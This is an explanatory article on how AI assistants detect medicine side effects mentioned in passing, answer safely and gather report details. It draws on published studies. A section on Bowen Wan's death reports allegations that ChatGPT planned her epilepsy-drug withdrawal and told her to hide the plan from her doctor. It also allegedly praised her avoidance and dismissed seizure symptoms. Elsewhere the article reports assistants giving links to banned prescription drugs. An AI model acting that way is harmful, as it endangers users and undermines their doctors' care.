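> Flag this message if the user presents an unwanted medical event as having happened to a real person who is taking or has taken a medicine. Include side effects mentioned in passing, medicines that didn't work, and events after an overdose or after stopping a medicine. Ignore the illness being treated, questions about what might happen, fiction and exercises. Use the earlier conversation to work out who takes which medicine.

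This method is the easiest to adapt, because a developer can handle a new hard case by adding a sentence. It is also the most expensive to run on everything. According to *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, the fees for commercial models may be prohibitive for people who monitor public posts.

An AI assistant is in a better position because its model already processes each message to answer it. Adding the definition to the assistant's standing instructions takes little extra computation, but the model then has to edit the email and check for side effects at the same time, and the company gets no separate record of the model's decisions unless it requests one. A second request to a model, used only for detection, takes more computation but produces a result that the company can store and test.

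The usual compromise is a small filter followed by a stronger model. If an assistant receives a million messages a day and a small classifier passes on 2% of them, the large model processes only 20,000. But the large model can't catch disclosures that the filter rejects. If the filter catches 95% of real disclosures and the large model recognises 90% of those, the two together catch 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The filter therefore has to let doubtful messages through. The opioid study recommends the same approach, with a language model as the filter and people as the second stage. It found that language models caught more of the relevant posts but sometimes raised more false alarms, and judged this worthwhile because reviewers could discard the false alarms.

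A manufacturer's assistant may receive only a few thousand messages a day, so it makes sense to run a capable model on every one. The expense is small compared with the consequences of missing a report that has a 15-day deadline. A general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users has more reason to filter messages first.

### A drug company's chatbot

Software of this kind has existed for some years. *Artificial intelligence in the field of pharmacy practice*, a 2023 review, describes a virtual assistant that recognised adverse events and automatically exported them to the drug company. Abedu, Owolabi and colleagues give a fuller account in *Experiences Developing an AI Chatbot in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2026). Their chatbot answers questions about medicines in Canada, such as how to store them or whether two are safe together. The paper identifies their partner only as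 "a global pharmaceutical company", but two of the nine authors work in Montreal for Sandoz, which makes generic medicines.

The chatbot handles a question in several steps:

1. One trained recogniser looks for the name of a medicine and another looks for an adverse event.
2. If the medicine comes in several forms, such as tablets and injections, the chatbot asks which one the user means and remembers the answer.
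3. It searches the company's list of frequently asked questions. If nothing matches closely enough, it searches the medicine's official Canadian product document and a list of approved websites.
4. A language model writes an answer from what the search found, and the chatbot shows it with its sources and a confidence score.
5. If the recogniser found an adverse event, the chatbot also shows an advisory on how to report it through a formal channel, and holds back recommendations that might be unsafe.
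6. The system stores a separate record of the event, including the medicine under discussion, and shares it with the people responsible for reviewing it.

Separating the record from the answer is a good design because the company receives the information even if the user ignores the advisory. The company can also get a usable record when the user names the medicine in one message and the symptom in another.

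During development, Abedu and colleagues found that a language model alone sometimes missed adverse events, partly because users described them indirectly and partly because some were uncommon and specific to one product. They give the example of a medicated skin patch that keeps falling off. This can cause adverse reactions, and the company has to report such incidents, but "it won't stay on" doesn't sound like a medical complaint. The company's experts noticed that the chatbot was also missing brand names and some medicines' adverse events.

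The team responded by collecting descriptions of adverse events from product documents and databases of past reports, and training the recogniser on them. For medicine names, they added suggestions as the user types, a spelling corrector, and a step that links each brand name to its generic name. These changes suit a company with a limited range of products. A general-purpose assistant would need to cover every medicine on the market, and it would be impractical for it to suggest drug names while someone types an email.

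The paper gives no recall or precision for either recogniser, so readers can't tell how many adverse events the finished chatbot still misses. It also doesn't describe a step that separates "Can this cause a rash?" from "This gave me a rash." That distinction is important because many people who ask a chatbot about drugs will mention side effects they don't have. The recogniser may also be weakest on new reactions, because it was trained on product documents and past reports, which describe reactions somebody has already noticed.

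The chatbot also gives a standard reply to irrelevant questions, such as a request for an apple pie recipe. In the published design, the recognisers run before the step that writes the answer. Any similar system should keep that order, because otherwise a user who mentioned swollen lips while asking for the recipe would receive only the standard reply.

### How well the methods perform

A detector's recall is the share of real disclosures that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real disclosures. Many studies combine these two measures of performance in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

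Li and Lin tested several methods on two older collections of patients' own words. The first, CADEC, from 2015, contains reviews from AskAPatient, a website where people rate their medicines. Li and Lin used 7,474 short texts from it, of which 2,478 described an adverse reaction. The second, part of a 2017 set called TwiMed, supplied 625 tweets, of which 232 described one.

| Method | Reviews: recall | Reviews: precision | Tweets: recall | Tweets: precision |
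|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network design from 2016 | 66% | 61% | 66% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted without examples | 81% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 79% | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with five worked examples | 88% | 86% | 84% | 81% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned with explanations | 93% | 92% | 86% | 86% |

In the reviews, the fine-tuned model missed about 170 of the 2,478 reactions and GPT-4o without examples missed about 515.

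Written reasoning produced part of the improvement. Li and Lin gave GPT-4o each training text with its correct label and had it write out the reasoning. One of their examples is a person who takes aspirin at night for a cold and wakes with a rash. They then trained the smaller Llama model to produce the reasoning before the answer. For the prompted version, they sorted unlabelled texts into five groups by meaning, picked the most typical text from each, and wrote the reasoning by hand. Removing the reasoning from these five examples lowered the F1 score by about three points on the reviews and one on the tweets.

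Reasoning helped most with unclear messages. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 75% recall and 75% precision on 100 tweets selected for their vague wording and loose logic. Fine-tuning with explanations raised recall to 83% and precision to 81%. Casual remarks are often vague, so these figures may be a better guide to performance on them than the overall scores.

The fine-tuned model's lead should be read with caution because the model trained on texts from the same collection as the test, labelled by the same rules, while the prompted models saw at most five examples. To have the same advantage on chats with an assistant, it would need thousands of them labelled for training. The prompted models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the gap may well have narrowed or closed.

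Language models identify medicines in text much more reliably than adverse events. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called MultiADE, which draws on medical records, scientific papers and social media. GPT-4, given five examples, reached an F1 score of about 92% for names of medicines but only 52% to 69% for adverse events. Medicines have a limited number of names, whereas people can describe a symptom in almost any words. Tests of this kind can also penalise a system for marking "swollen" where the annotators marked "lips have been a bit swollen", a difference that would matter little to someone deciding whether to review the message.

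Scores also depend heavily on how varied the messages are. Since the 2010s, teams have tested their systems on the same data at an annual workshop, Social Media Mining for Health. *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health (#SMM4H)* (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues, 2026) reports that 110 teams from 31 countries registered for the latest round. The year before, one team's systems scored 0.951 on Reddit posts about the shingles vaccine, but an averaged F1 of only 0.633 on posts about medicines in general in English, French, German and Russian (*Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers*, 2025).

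The multilingual task added Mandarin, Japanese and Farsi in 2026, with no training examples in Farsi. *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026* (Das, Aich and Chowdhury, 2026) reports a score of 0.609 on this task, against an average of 0.547 for all entries. The system was a fine-tuned classifier, and a current large language model might do better. Still, a company whose assistant works in seven languages should not assume that a good score in English applies to the other six.

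*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies published up to March 2026. Language models did better at well-defined tasks, such as extracting facts from text, than at open-ended medical reasoning. That is encouraging for detection, where an assistant only has to identify what a message presents as having happened. But most of the studies used existing data or benchmarks rather than testing systems in use, and false alarms were common. In studies of interactions between medicines, for example, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often reported interactions that were not in the reference list.

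### Public posts and private chats

None of these scores come from private conversations with an AI assistant. People go to AskAPatient to review a medicine, so the subject is clear and side effects are often the main point, whereas the lisinopril user came for help with an email. In each of Li and Lin's collections, about a third or more of the texts described a reaction. The proportion in ordinary chats is bound to be far lower, so a larger share of a detector's flags will be false.

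Chats also contain material that is rare in drug reviews, such as exam questions, short stories and other people's emails. A user may mention the medicine, the symptom and who is affected in separate messages over an hour, whereas a review gives these details in one place. The texts in Li and Lin's test were no more than a few dozen words long, so the test could not show whether a model would connect a symptom with a medicine mentioned much earlier in a conversation.

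Some of the differences make chats easier to interpret. Users generally want the assistant to understand them, so they may explain more than they would in a tweet, and the assistant can ask about anything unclear. The people differ as well. Many people who take blood pressure tablets are older, but *Pharmacovigilance in the digital age* (2025), a review by FDA scientists, notes that American users of X are predominantly young and that social media users may not represent the wider population.

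What patients tell a pharmacist may be closer to what users tell a chatbot. Nishioka, Watabe and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse Event Signal Detection Using Patients’ Concerns in Pharmaceutical Care Records*, tested models on the concerns of Japanese cancer patients. These patients were speaking privately about their own care, as a chatbot user might. But they were speaking to a health professional about their treatment, so even these records are little help in estimating how often a model would notice swollen lips mentioned in an apology.

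The FDA scientists' review cites French research which found that forum posts described reactions in less detail than reports in the national database but contained more unexpected ones. If chats are similar, a detector that recognises only the reactions already on the label would miss the unexpected ones, which are much of the reason to search chats.

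## Looking after the person first

Once the assistant has noticed the swollen lips, the user's safety comes before any report. The swelling could spread to the throat within hours, whereas a manufacturer has at least 15 days to file a report, which may help other patients months from now. The assistant should give the warning before the email, because the user may close the window as soon as the email is ready.

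A system can easily put reporting ahead of the person's safety. The Canadian drug company's chatbot responds to an adverse event with an advisory on how to report it. On its own, that advisory would leave the lisinopril user with a form and no warning that the swelling might be dangerous.

### The order of the reply

A good reply takes five steps, and the user sees only the last four:

1. **Judge how urgent the problem is.** The assistant should go by the symptom, the medicine and the timing, and not by how worried the user sounds. "A bit swollen" is a relaxed way to describe something that can kill.
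2. **State plainly what needs emergency care.** The reply should name signs that the user can check, such as trouble swallowing. "Seek help if symptoms worsen" leaves the user to guess which symptoms matter.
3. **Advise on the medicine.** Usually this means carrying on with a prescribed medicine until a clinician has advised otherwise.
4. **Name whom to contact, and how soon.** "Call your doctor today" is more useful than "consult a healthcare professional".
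5. **Return to what the user asked.** The user still needs the email.

The assistant has to judge urgency from very little information. It could ask whether the user is breathing normally, but the user may answer an hour later or not at all. Conditional advice, such as "call an ambulance if your tongue swells", is useful even if the user never replies. Questions that matter only for reporting the side effect can wait.

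Stopping a medicine suddenly can do more harm than the side effect, which is why people are advised to keep taking it. People who abruptly stop a beta blocker, a type of heart medicine, can have chest pain or a heart attack, and people who stop an epilepsy medicine can have seizures. After months on steroid tablets, a person's body may no longer make enough of its own steroid hormones to manage without the tablets.

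For some reactions, such as lip swelling on lisinopril, the official advice is to stop taking the medicine at once. An assistant with a flat rule against stopping any prescribed medicine would give a user with lip swelling the wrong advice. The assistant needs to check what the label says about the particular reaction.

### Three replies to the lisinopril user

One of the main warnings on lisinopril's official US label is about angioedema, a swelling of the face, lips, tongue or throat. It can begin at any time during treatment, even after years without trouble, and some cases have been fatal. Swelling of the tongue or voice box is especially likely to block the airway. According to the label, patients should report any such swelling immediately and take no more lisinopril until they have spoken to the doctor who prescribed it. The UK's National Health Service is more cautious, and advises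 people on lisinopril to call 999 if their lips, mouth, throat or tongue suddenly swell.

The usual allergy tablets may not help, because this kind of swelling generally doesn't come from histamine, the chemical they block. The user shouldn't take one and wait.

Suppose the user is in the United States and the email is a long-winded update about a budget. A good reply would be:

> Swollen lips can be a serious reaction to lisinopril. Call 911 now if the swelling is spreading or reaches your tongue or throat, or if you have any trouble breathing, swallowing or speaking.
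>
> If none of that is happening, don't take any more lisinopril for now, and call your doctor today, even if the swelling stays mild. If you can't get through quickly, go to urgent care or an emergency room.
>
> Here's the shorter email:
>
> "Hi Dana, the budget is done except for one figure from sales. I'll send it to you on Thursday."

The warning comes first because a user who saw the email first might copy it and leave. The reply does not diagnose angioedema because the assistant can't do that from one sentence. It also leaves out how common the reaction is and how the drug causes it, since neither would change what the user should do this afternoon.

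An alarmist reply might read:

> STOP what you are doing. You are having a life-threatening allergic reaction and your throat could close at any moment. Stop all your medicines immediately and call 911. Lisinopril can also cause kidney failure, liver failure and dangerously high potassium. I can't help with your email until you confirm that you are safe.

The call to 911 is the easiest part of this to defend, given the British advice. The rest treats a possibility as a diagnosis. "All your medicines" might include one that is dangerous to stop, and the other side effects are unrelated to swollen lips. Withholding the email also gives the user a good reason not to mention a symptom again.

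The third reply ignores the remark:

> No need to apologise! Here's a shorter version: "Hi Dana, the budget is done except for one figure from sales. I'll send it to you on Thursday."

This reply has no faults if judged only against the request. Adding "I hope your lips feel better soon" would arguably make it worse, because the user could take the friendly tone to mean there was nothing to worry about.

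### When one sentence is enough

Now suppose the user had written, "Sorry if I'm slow, I've had a dry cough since I started lisinopril." A dry cough is a common side effect of lisinopril. It is a nuisance but rarely dangerous. The assistant should shorten the email first and then add one sentence:

> A dry cough is a common side effect of lisinopril. I'd suggest you keep taking it for now but mention the cough to your doctor, who may be able to switch you to something else.

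The medicine is the same as before, but the advice about the next tablet is the opposite. The remarks in this table are invented, but the advice follows the usual official guidance for each reaction.

| Remark | How soon to get help | What to do about the medicine | Whom to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My tongue feels thick since I started lisinopril." | Now | Take no more | Emergency services |
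| "My lips are a bit swollen since I started lisinopril." | Today, or now if it spreads | Take no more until a doctor has advised | Doctor or urgent care; emergency services if it spreads |
| "I've come out in a rash three weeks into lamotrigine." | Today, or now with fever, blisters or mouth sores | Ask before the next dose | The prescriber or an out-of-hours doctor; emergency services for the worse signs |
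| "Metoprolol makes me so tired." | In the next week or so | Keep taking it, because stopping suddenly can harm the heart | The prescriber or a pharmacist |
| "I've had a dry cough since I started lisinopril." | At the next convenient chance | Keep taking it | The prescriber or a pharmacist |

Lamotrigine, a medicine for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, is the hardest of these cases. The rash it causes is usually harmless but occasionally becomes life-threatening, so doctors generally stop the drug at the first sign of a rash unless something else is clearly the cause. But a person with epilepsy who stops taking it may have seizures. The assistant should urge the user to see a doctor the same day, and leave the decision about stopping the drug to the doctor.

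### How models' advice compared with a doctor's

*Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well nine language models handled side effects of psychiatric medicines. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two specialised for medicine. Much stronger models have since replaced all nine, so the scores are out of date, but the paper's breakdown of a good reply is still useful.

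The team built a benchmark, Psych-ADR, from Reddit posts written in 2019, before chatbots could have written many of them. They used software to search ten forums and found 19,252 posts that mentioned both a psychiatric medicine and an unpleasant symptom. Two doctors and a medical student read a random 250. All three agreed at first on only 48% and settled the rest together. They dropped 11 posts as irrelevant. Of the remaining posts, 133 described an adverse drug reaction and 106 did not.

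Claude 3 Opus was the best at distinguishing posts that described a reaction from those that didn't, with 77% accuracy and an F1 score of 76. Answering "yes" to every post would have achieved 56% accuracy, and Claude 3 Haiku did barely better because it wrongly flagged 97% of the posts that described no reaction. Even Opus wrongly flagged 42% of them. The models also had to classify the type of reaction in each of the 133 posts, such as a withdrawal effect or one that depends on the dose. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest accuracy, 74%, when given five similar examples. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 70%.

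To test the advice itself, the most experienced of the doctors wrote a reply to each post that described a reaction. Chandra and colleagues compared the models' replies with the doctor's on four axes:

| Axis | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A formula that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs | About 11 years for the doctor's replies; significantly more for every model's |
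| Emotion and tone | Software that counts words in eight categories | No significant difference |
| Harm-reduction strategies | The share of the model's suggestions that agreed with the doctor's reply | From 54.71% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 70.86% (OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model) |
| Actionability | Whether each suggestion was practical, relevant, specific and clear | 0.46 for the doctor; 0.35 to 0.44 for the models |

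The 70.86% is the share of suggestions that one particular doctor had also made, not the share that were correct. Another doctor might have made some of the suggestions that failed. Most of the failures were general tips about diet and sleep, which are probably harmless but don't replace advice about the medicine. Omissions also don't lower the score. If a model only suggested that the lisinopril user ring the doctor, and an expert had suggested that too, the model would score 100% without mentioning the airway.

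The models averaged 0.403 on actionability, 12.32% lower than the doctor's 0.46. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave a model credit for a practical suggestion only if it also agreed with the doctor's reply. The doctor's suggestions were more practical but slightly less clear than any model's.

The doctor's replies followed a set order of sympathy, information on the diagnosis, a request for more details, advice and closing questions. That order suits a Reddit post read at leisure, but if a user reported swollen lips, it would put the urgent advice fourth.

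### What newer evidence there is

Evidence on current assistants is thin given how widely they are used. In November 2026 the Korea Consumer Agency, a public body, published an inspection of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. According to The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026), ChatGPT and Perplexity gave medical information based on symptoms alone, without checking the person's age, existing illnesses or current medicines. An assistant that doesn't ask about current medicines can't recognise swollen lips as a drug reaction unless the user happens to name the drug. When inspectors asked how to buy prescription medicines that Korea bans from online sale, ChatGPT and Perplexity supplied links in all three tests, Claude in one and Gemini in none. The inspection was a spot check with a handful of questions and did not measure how the services respond to a symptom mentioned in passing.

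In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter looked for studies of real patients rather than volunteers acting out a scenario, and found few. In one trial, 100 patients used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. In a Danish study of psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025, researchers found 38 cases in which chatbot use had harmed a patient, fewer than one in a thousand of the patients the service treated. Reiter concludes that chatbots are usually safe but occasionally harm people, especially their mental health.

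The Danish figure counts only harm that a clinician heard about and recorded, so the true number is probably higher. Neither study was mainly about medicines, but specialists from French pharmacovigilance centres address harm from medicines directly in *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* (Barus, de Canecaude, Schiro and colleagues, 2026).

### The death of Bowen Wan

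An assistant can also notice a symptom and wrongly reassure the user about it. That is one of the allegations in a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy.

*Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) reports that Wan took lamotrigine, which reduced her seizures but sometimes made it hard for her to find words. Amazon laid her off in late 2025, and she needed a new job within months to keep her chance of staying in the United States. She feared the side effect would spoil her interviews, and in January 2026 she began asking ChatGPT about lowering her dose. She died around February 12, and the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

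Wan's parents sued OpenAI on October 27, 2026. According to their complaint, ChatGPT sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor, but it also wrote a 25-day schedule for stopping lamotrigine and repeatedly encouraged her to continue when she had doubts. Her daily dose fell from 400 milligrams to zero. Before an appointment on January 29, ChatGPT told her not to mention the plan to her doctor. After she declined a blood test that would have shown her level of the drug falling, it praised her "very robust avoidance strategy."

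The New York Times had access to all of Wan's chats. According to the transcripts, by February 10 she had stopped the drug and was telling ChatGPT about fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures. Someone with epilepsy who may be having seizures after just stopping her medicine needs urgent medical help. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT instead reassured her that her symptoms were only withdrawal and that the brain usually recovers to be clearer and more stable than before.

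*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts an earlier exchange, reported by the Times, in which Wan asked whether she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT said yes and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard of the term.

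Nobody has established that the advice caused Wan's death. The allegation that coming off the drug contributed to it "has not been tested in court", according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medicine as prescribed, although uncontrolled seizures raise the risk. The schedule was not unusually fast in itself, since lamotrigine's US label recommends a withdrawal over at least two weeks. But the label is written for doctors, who can watch for seizures and start another drug, and Wan's family says her doctor did not know she was stopping.

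The parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the case an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Wan had mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired on February 13, the day before a family friend found her body. Retiring the model removes one source of bad advice, but its successors would need to be tested on the same messages to see how they respond.

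Wan and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages in about three years, and she told it that she saw it as a friend. An assistant that has helped to plan a withdrawal may find it hard to recognise that the withdrawal is going wrong, so it should judge the urgency of each new symptom regardless of its earlier advice.

### People who changed their medicines on AI advice

The Korea Consumer Agency also surveyed 500 adults and found that 110 (22%) had stopped or changed a prescribed medicine based on AI information, without consulting a professional. Fifty-six of those 110 (50.9%) reported that their illness got worse or that they had an abnormal reaction.

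The most common problems were mild ones such as heartburn and indigestion, which 30 of the 110 people (27.3%) reported. A further problem, reported by 21 people (19.1%), was a setback in their treatment, and 16 (14.5%) needed further treatment or medicine for a severe reaction. The Korea Daily's headline describes the problems overall as "serious side effects". The three counts add up to more than 56, so some people must have reported more than one problem.

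The survey's main limitation is its sample. According to *AI가 큰 병 아니래서 버텼는데* (Kim, 2026), a newspaper feature produced jointly with the agency, the agency questioned only people who had used AI for information about medicines in the past year and had then bought or taken something. The 22% therefore can't be generalised to all users of AI assistants or to all Koreans. The survey also had no comparison group of people who changed their medicines without AI, some of whom would also have got worse. People often change a medicine because they already feel ill. Even if the sample had been random, the 50.9% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, because it is based on only 110 people.

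The survey still supports the default advice to speak to a clinician before changing a prescription, since 26.6% of all respondents had delayed or skipped a hospital visit because they trusted AI information. Kim's article opens with a man in his thirties who asked an AI about repeated stomach pain and diarrhoea. The AI made the problem sound fairly minor and recommended a medicine. He took it and waited to improve, but he got worse, and a hospital eventually found that he was seriously ill.

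### Whether the warnings are worth the interruption

Some users will find unrequested health advice intrusive. The lisinopril user wanted a shorter email, and may have been at work with a colleague looking at the screen. If assistants respond to every mention of a medicine with a warning, people will learn to skip the warnings, including the rare one that could save their life.

Some evidence supports this worry. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that false alarms about side effects could frighten patients, lead them to abandon treatment and make clinicians tired of alerts. In Korea, the major assistants already recommend consulting a professional when they answer health questions, but only 30% of the people surveyed had consulted one before buying a medicine. The rest had missed the recommendation or gone ahead anyway.

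That recommendation is much the same whatever the question, so users can easily stop reading it. A warning should be harder to overlook if it names the user's medicine and symptom and appears only when there is something to do about them. This is plausible but unproven, because the Korean survey did not compare different kinds of warning.

The assistant should also weigh the interruption against what the user might lose without a warning. Suppose only one in fifty people who mention swollen lips on lisinopril is in real danger, and the warning takes 20 seconds to read. Fifty people would then spend about 17 minutes in total reading it so that one could get help in time, and few of the other 49 would object if they knew that. A warning of the same length about a dry cough would achieve very little, so the assistant should keep it to a sentence, or leave it out if the user has said that a doctor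 is already changing the tablets.

The assistant should also avoid repeating itself. If the lisinopril user replies, "Thanks, I'm seeing the doctor at four, can you make the email a bit warmer?", the assistant should make the email warmer and bring up the swelling again only if the user mentions that it has spread or something new has happened.

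## Confirming the details without interrogating the user

Once the lisinopril user has the warning and the shorter email, the assistant can turn to the report. The message is one fact short of a complete case report, and the assistant could get that fact with a single question. A reporting form has fields for far more, but someone who only wanted help with an email is unlikely to put up with being asked for all of it.

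### The missing detail

The message doesn't yet have an identifiable patient, but one detail, such as an age group or sex, would be enough. The reporter is easier to identify because, under section 6.1 of the European Medicines Agency's edition of E2D(R1), a name, a contact detail or just being a consumer is enough.

A username alone does not show that a real patient or reporter exists. On digital platforms, a person must also have experienced the event or know about it first-hand to count as a reporter. The table applies these rules to invented messages.

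| Message | Identifiable patient? | Identifiable reporter? |
|---|---|---|
| "My lips have been a bit swollen since I started lisinopril on Monday." | No | Yes, a consumer describing their own symptom |
| The same, from an account called "bluebird52" | No | Yes, but the username adds nothing |
| The same, plus "I'm 52." | Yes, by age | Yes |
| "I won't give my name, but I'm a woman and lisinopril made my lips swell." | Yes, by sex | Yes, because an anonymous reporter is acceptable |
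| "I saw Mum's ankles last night. They've swollen up on amlodipine." | Yes, by sex | Yes, because the user saw the swelling |
| "My neighbour says her sister's ankles swelled up on amlodipine." | Yes, by sex | Not yet, because the account is second-hand |

Second-hand accounts are incomplete, but a company should still try to confirm them where it can. The assistant could ask whether the neighbour's sister would be willing to describe the swelling herself.

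Asking for the user's age group is safer than inferring it from the first message. The user mentions a boss, so the user is probably an adult, and "adult" is an acceptable age group. But some sixteen-year-olds have jobs, and under the guideline, companies should avoid inferences in their reports. If the user has enrolled in a patient support programme, the company already has a patient number and doesn't need to ask.

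### What to ask, and in what order

The World Health Organization recommends collecting much more than the minimum, including the patient's medical history, the dose, the reason for taking the medicine, the dates of treatment and other medicines taken. These facts help an assessor judge the cause, but a report is valid without them.

An assistant should ask reporting questions only if the report has somewhere to go. If a user has said very little, this order makes sense:

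1. **Permission to ask.** The user came for something else and should be able to refuse. Agreeing to answer a question is also separate from agreeing to let the assistant send the answer to anyone.
2. **The medicine and its brand.** There is no report without a medicine, and the company name on the packet shows which manufacturer is responsible.
3. **What happened, and when.** Assessors need the timing to judge the cause, and reports often lack it.
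4. **How it turned out.** "How are your lips now?" may reveal that the user has been to hospital, which would make the event serious. It also gives the assistant another chance to catch an emergency.
5. **One detail about the patient.** Age is the best choice, because it helps assessors as well as meeting the criterion. Initials would also do, but they have no medical value. A personal question is easier to accept once the user can see what it is for.
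6. **Optional details.** These are the dose, other medicines, and whether the problem eased after the user stopped taking the medicine.

The assistant should skip anything the user has already mentioned, including earlier in the conversation. The lisinopril user has named the medicine, the event and the day it began, so the assistant can go almost straight to the missing detail:

> May I ask one thing for a side effect record? Roughly how old are you? Feel free to skip this.

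If the user replies "52", the message meets all four criteria. The assistant might then ask for the company name on the packet, if the user has it handy.

How much the assistant should ask depends on the event. Under E2D(R1), companies should give the highest follow-up priority to events that are both serious and unexpected. If someone reports sudden hearing loss on a medicine launched last month, it is worth asking the optional questions and whether a trained person may contact them. If someone reports a dry cough on lisinopril, the assistant should stop once it has the minimum information.

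The assistant should stop sooner if the user declines, ignores a question or goes back to the email. Asking again would probably add little and might discourage the user from mentioning symptoms in future. The assistant should always accept "I don't know" as an answer.

### Forms, apps and chatbots

People's complaints about long forms are one reason to ask only a few questions. In *Consumers’ experiences and perspectives on reporting adverse drug reactions using digital tools*, Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australians who had had a reaction to a medicine, and took them through the national regulator's online form. One thought that spending 20 minutes to half an hour on it would put people off. Others found "route of administration" and "recovered/resolved with sequelae" (recovered, but with lasting effects) confusing. Several warned that people might abandon the form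 at a compulsory question they couldn't answer. Interviewees suggested collecting the essentials first and following up later.

The guideline, by contrast, encourages companies to use a detailed questionnaire at the first contact if possible. That makes some sense, since a chat user may never come back. Asking the questions in order of importance is a reasonable compromise, because the most useful facts are already on record whenever the user leaves. The interviews covered only the opinions of a small group of volunteers, and nobody counted abandoned reports, so we can't tell from them how many people give up on a long form.

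Professionals have similar complaints. In *A Web-Based Tool to Report Adverse Drug Reactions by Community Pharmacists*, everyone who tested an Australian reporting tool thought some fields could be removed. One tester doubted that the patient's weight was needed, and testers found the question about it intrusive enough to deter people from reporting.

Reporting seems to increase when it becomes easier. Dedefo and colleagues cite British figures of 30,025 reports in the year before the Yellow Card app appeared in 2015 and 55,159 in the year after. In Nigeria, consumers sent 55 reports in the year before a reporting app called Med Safety became available to them and 627 in the year after. Of the reports sent through that app, 97% were more than 70% complete. These are before-and-after comparisons, so publicity for the apps could explain some of the increase. Both apps also attract people who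 have already decided to report something, whereas the lisinopril user hasn't.

There is less evidence on collecting the facts by conversation. *Modern solutions*, a thesis by Hristova (2023), explored a chatbot as an alternative to a form for reporting problems with medical devices and supported its feasibility. *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms* compared the two for a general health assessment. Of 206 participants, 69.9% preferred the chatbot, even though it took longer. Its usability score was not statistically significantly higher (69.7 against 67.7), and the study had excluded 185 of the 391 people it recruited. In a small usability test of three digital forms, however, the conversational one came last.

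Language models can converse much more freely than the older chatbots. In *Administering in-trial interviews using an AI chatbot* (Byrom, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet interviewed a mock participant in a hypothetical lung cancer trial, removed personal details from the transcript and wrote a summary. One role-played interview cannot show how real patients would respond or how often the summaries would contain mistakes.

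### Questions that don't suggest the answer

A badly worded question can lead a user to report a symptom they otherwise wouldn't have. Part of the reason is the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. People also notice ordinary aches when someone asks about them, and then blame the medicine.

In the experiment *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect*, 31 of 44 participants reported at least one of 20 listed symptoms two minutes after intake, sooner than most medicines could act. More than half reported a headache. Participants who already had symptoms tended to report more. Among those who had read about the nocebo effect, 42% reported no symptoms, compared with 15% of those who had read a standard leaflet.

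*Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a systematic review, describes a study in which men with enlarged prostates reported a sexual side effect more often if researchers had told them about it. In another study, about a quarter of participants blamed their symptoms on a medicine that did not exist. But the effect does not always appear. Stronger warnings about acupuncture did not significantly increase reports of harm among people with back pain.

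In *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*, a panel of researchers who run malaria drug trials agreed that the best general question asks explicitly about changes in health, such as "Have you observed any change or new complaint since your last visit". They advised against asking about "any side effect from the drug", because that assumes the drug is the cause.

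A reporting conversation could follow the same principle:

| Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|
| "What other side effects has lisinopril given you?" | "Have you noticed any other changes in your health since Monday?" |
| "Did the swelling go down once you stopped the tablets?" | "How are your lips now?" and then "When did you last take a tablet?" |
| "So it was only mild?" | "How has it affected you?" |
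| "Anything else?" | "Are there other things you'd like to add?" |

The last pair comes from research on doctors' appointments. In *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps*, Spagnolli, Cenzato and Gamberini (2023) explain that "anything else" suggests the doctor expects the answer to be no. They also warn that a chatbot's questions can sound diagnostic and lead patients who report a symptom to expect a remedy.

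Open questions can miss things. *How experiences become data*, a study of two drug trials, found that a checklist of symptoms drew out more events than an open question, and that long interviews drew out still more. The extra answers did not change which events staff blamed on the medicines being tested. When a user mentions a side effect in passing, an open question is usually enough.

Safety questions are an exception. The assistant has to name the tongue, throat and breathing, because the user may not know that they matter. But after reading the warning, the user may start to notice a tightness in the throat that comes from worry. The assistant should therefore save the user's original, unprompted remark and record separately what the user added after the warning.

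### Keeping the user's own words

Under E2D(R1), a case report should include the words the reporter used, or an accurate translation. The company can add its own medical opinion, but must label it clearly as such. Suppose the lisinopril user has given an age of 52 and answered nothing else. A faithful summary would be:

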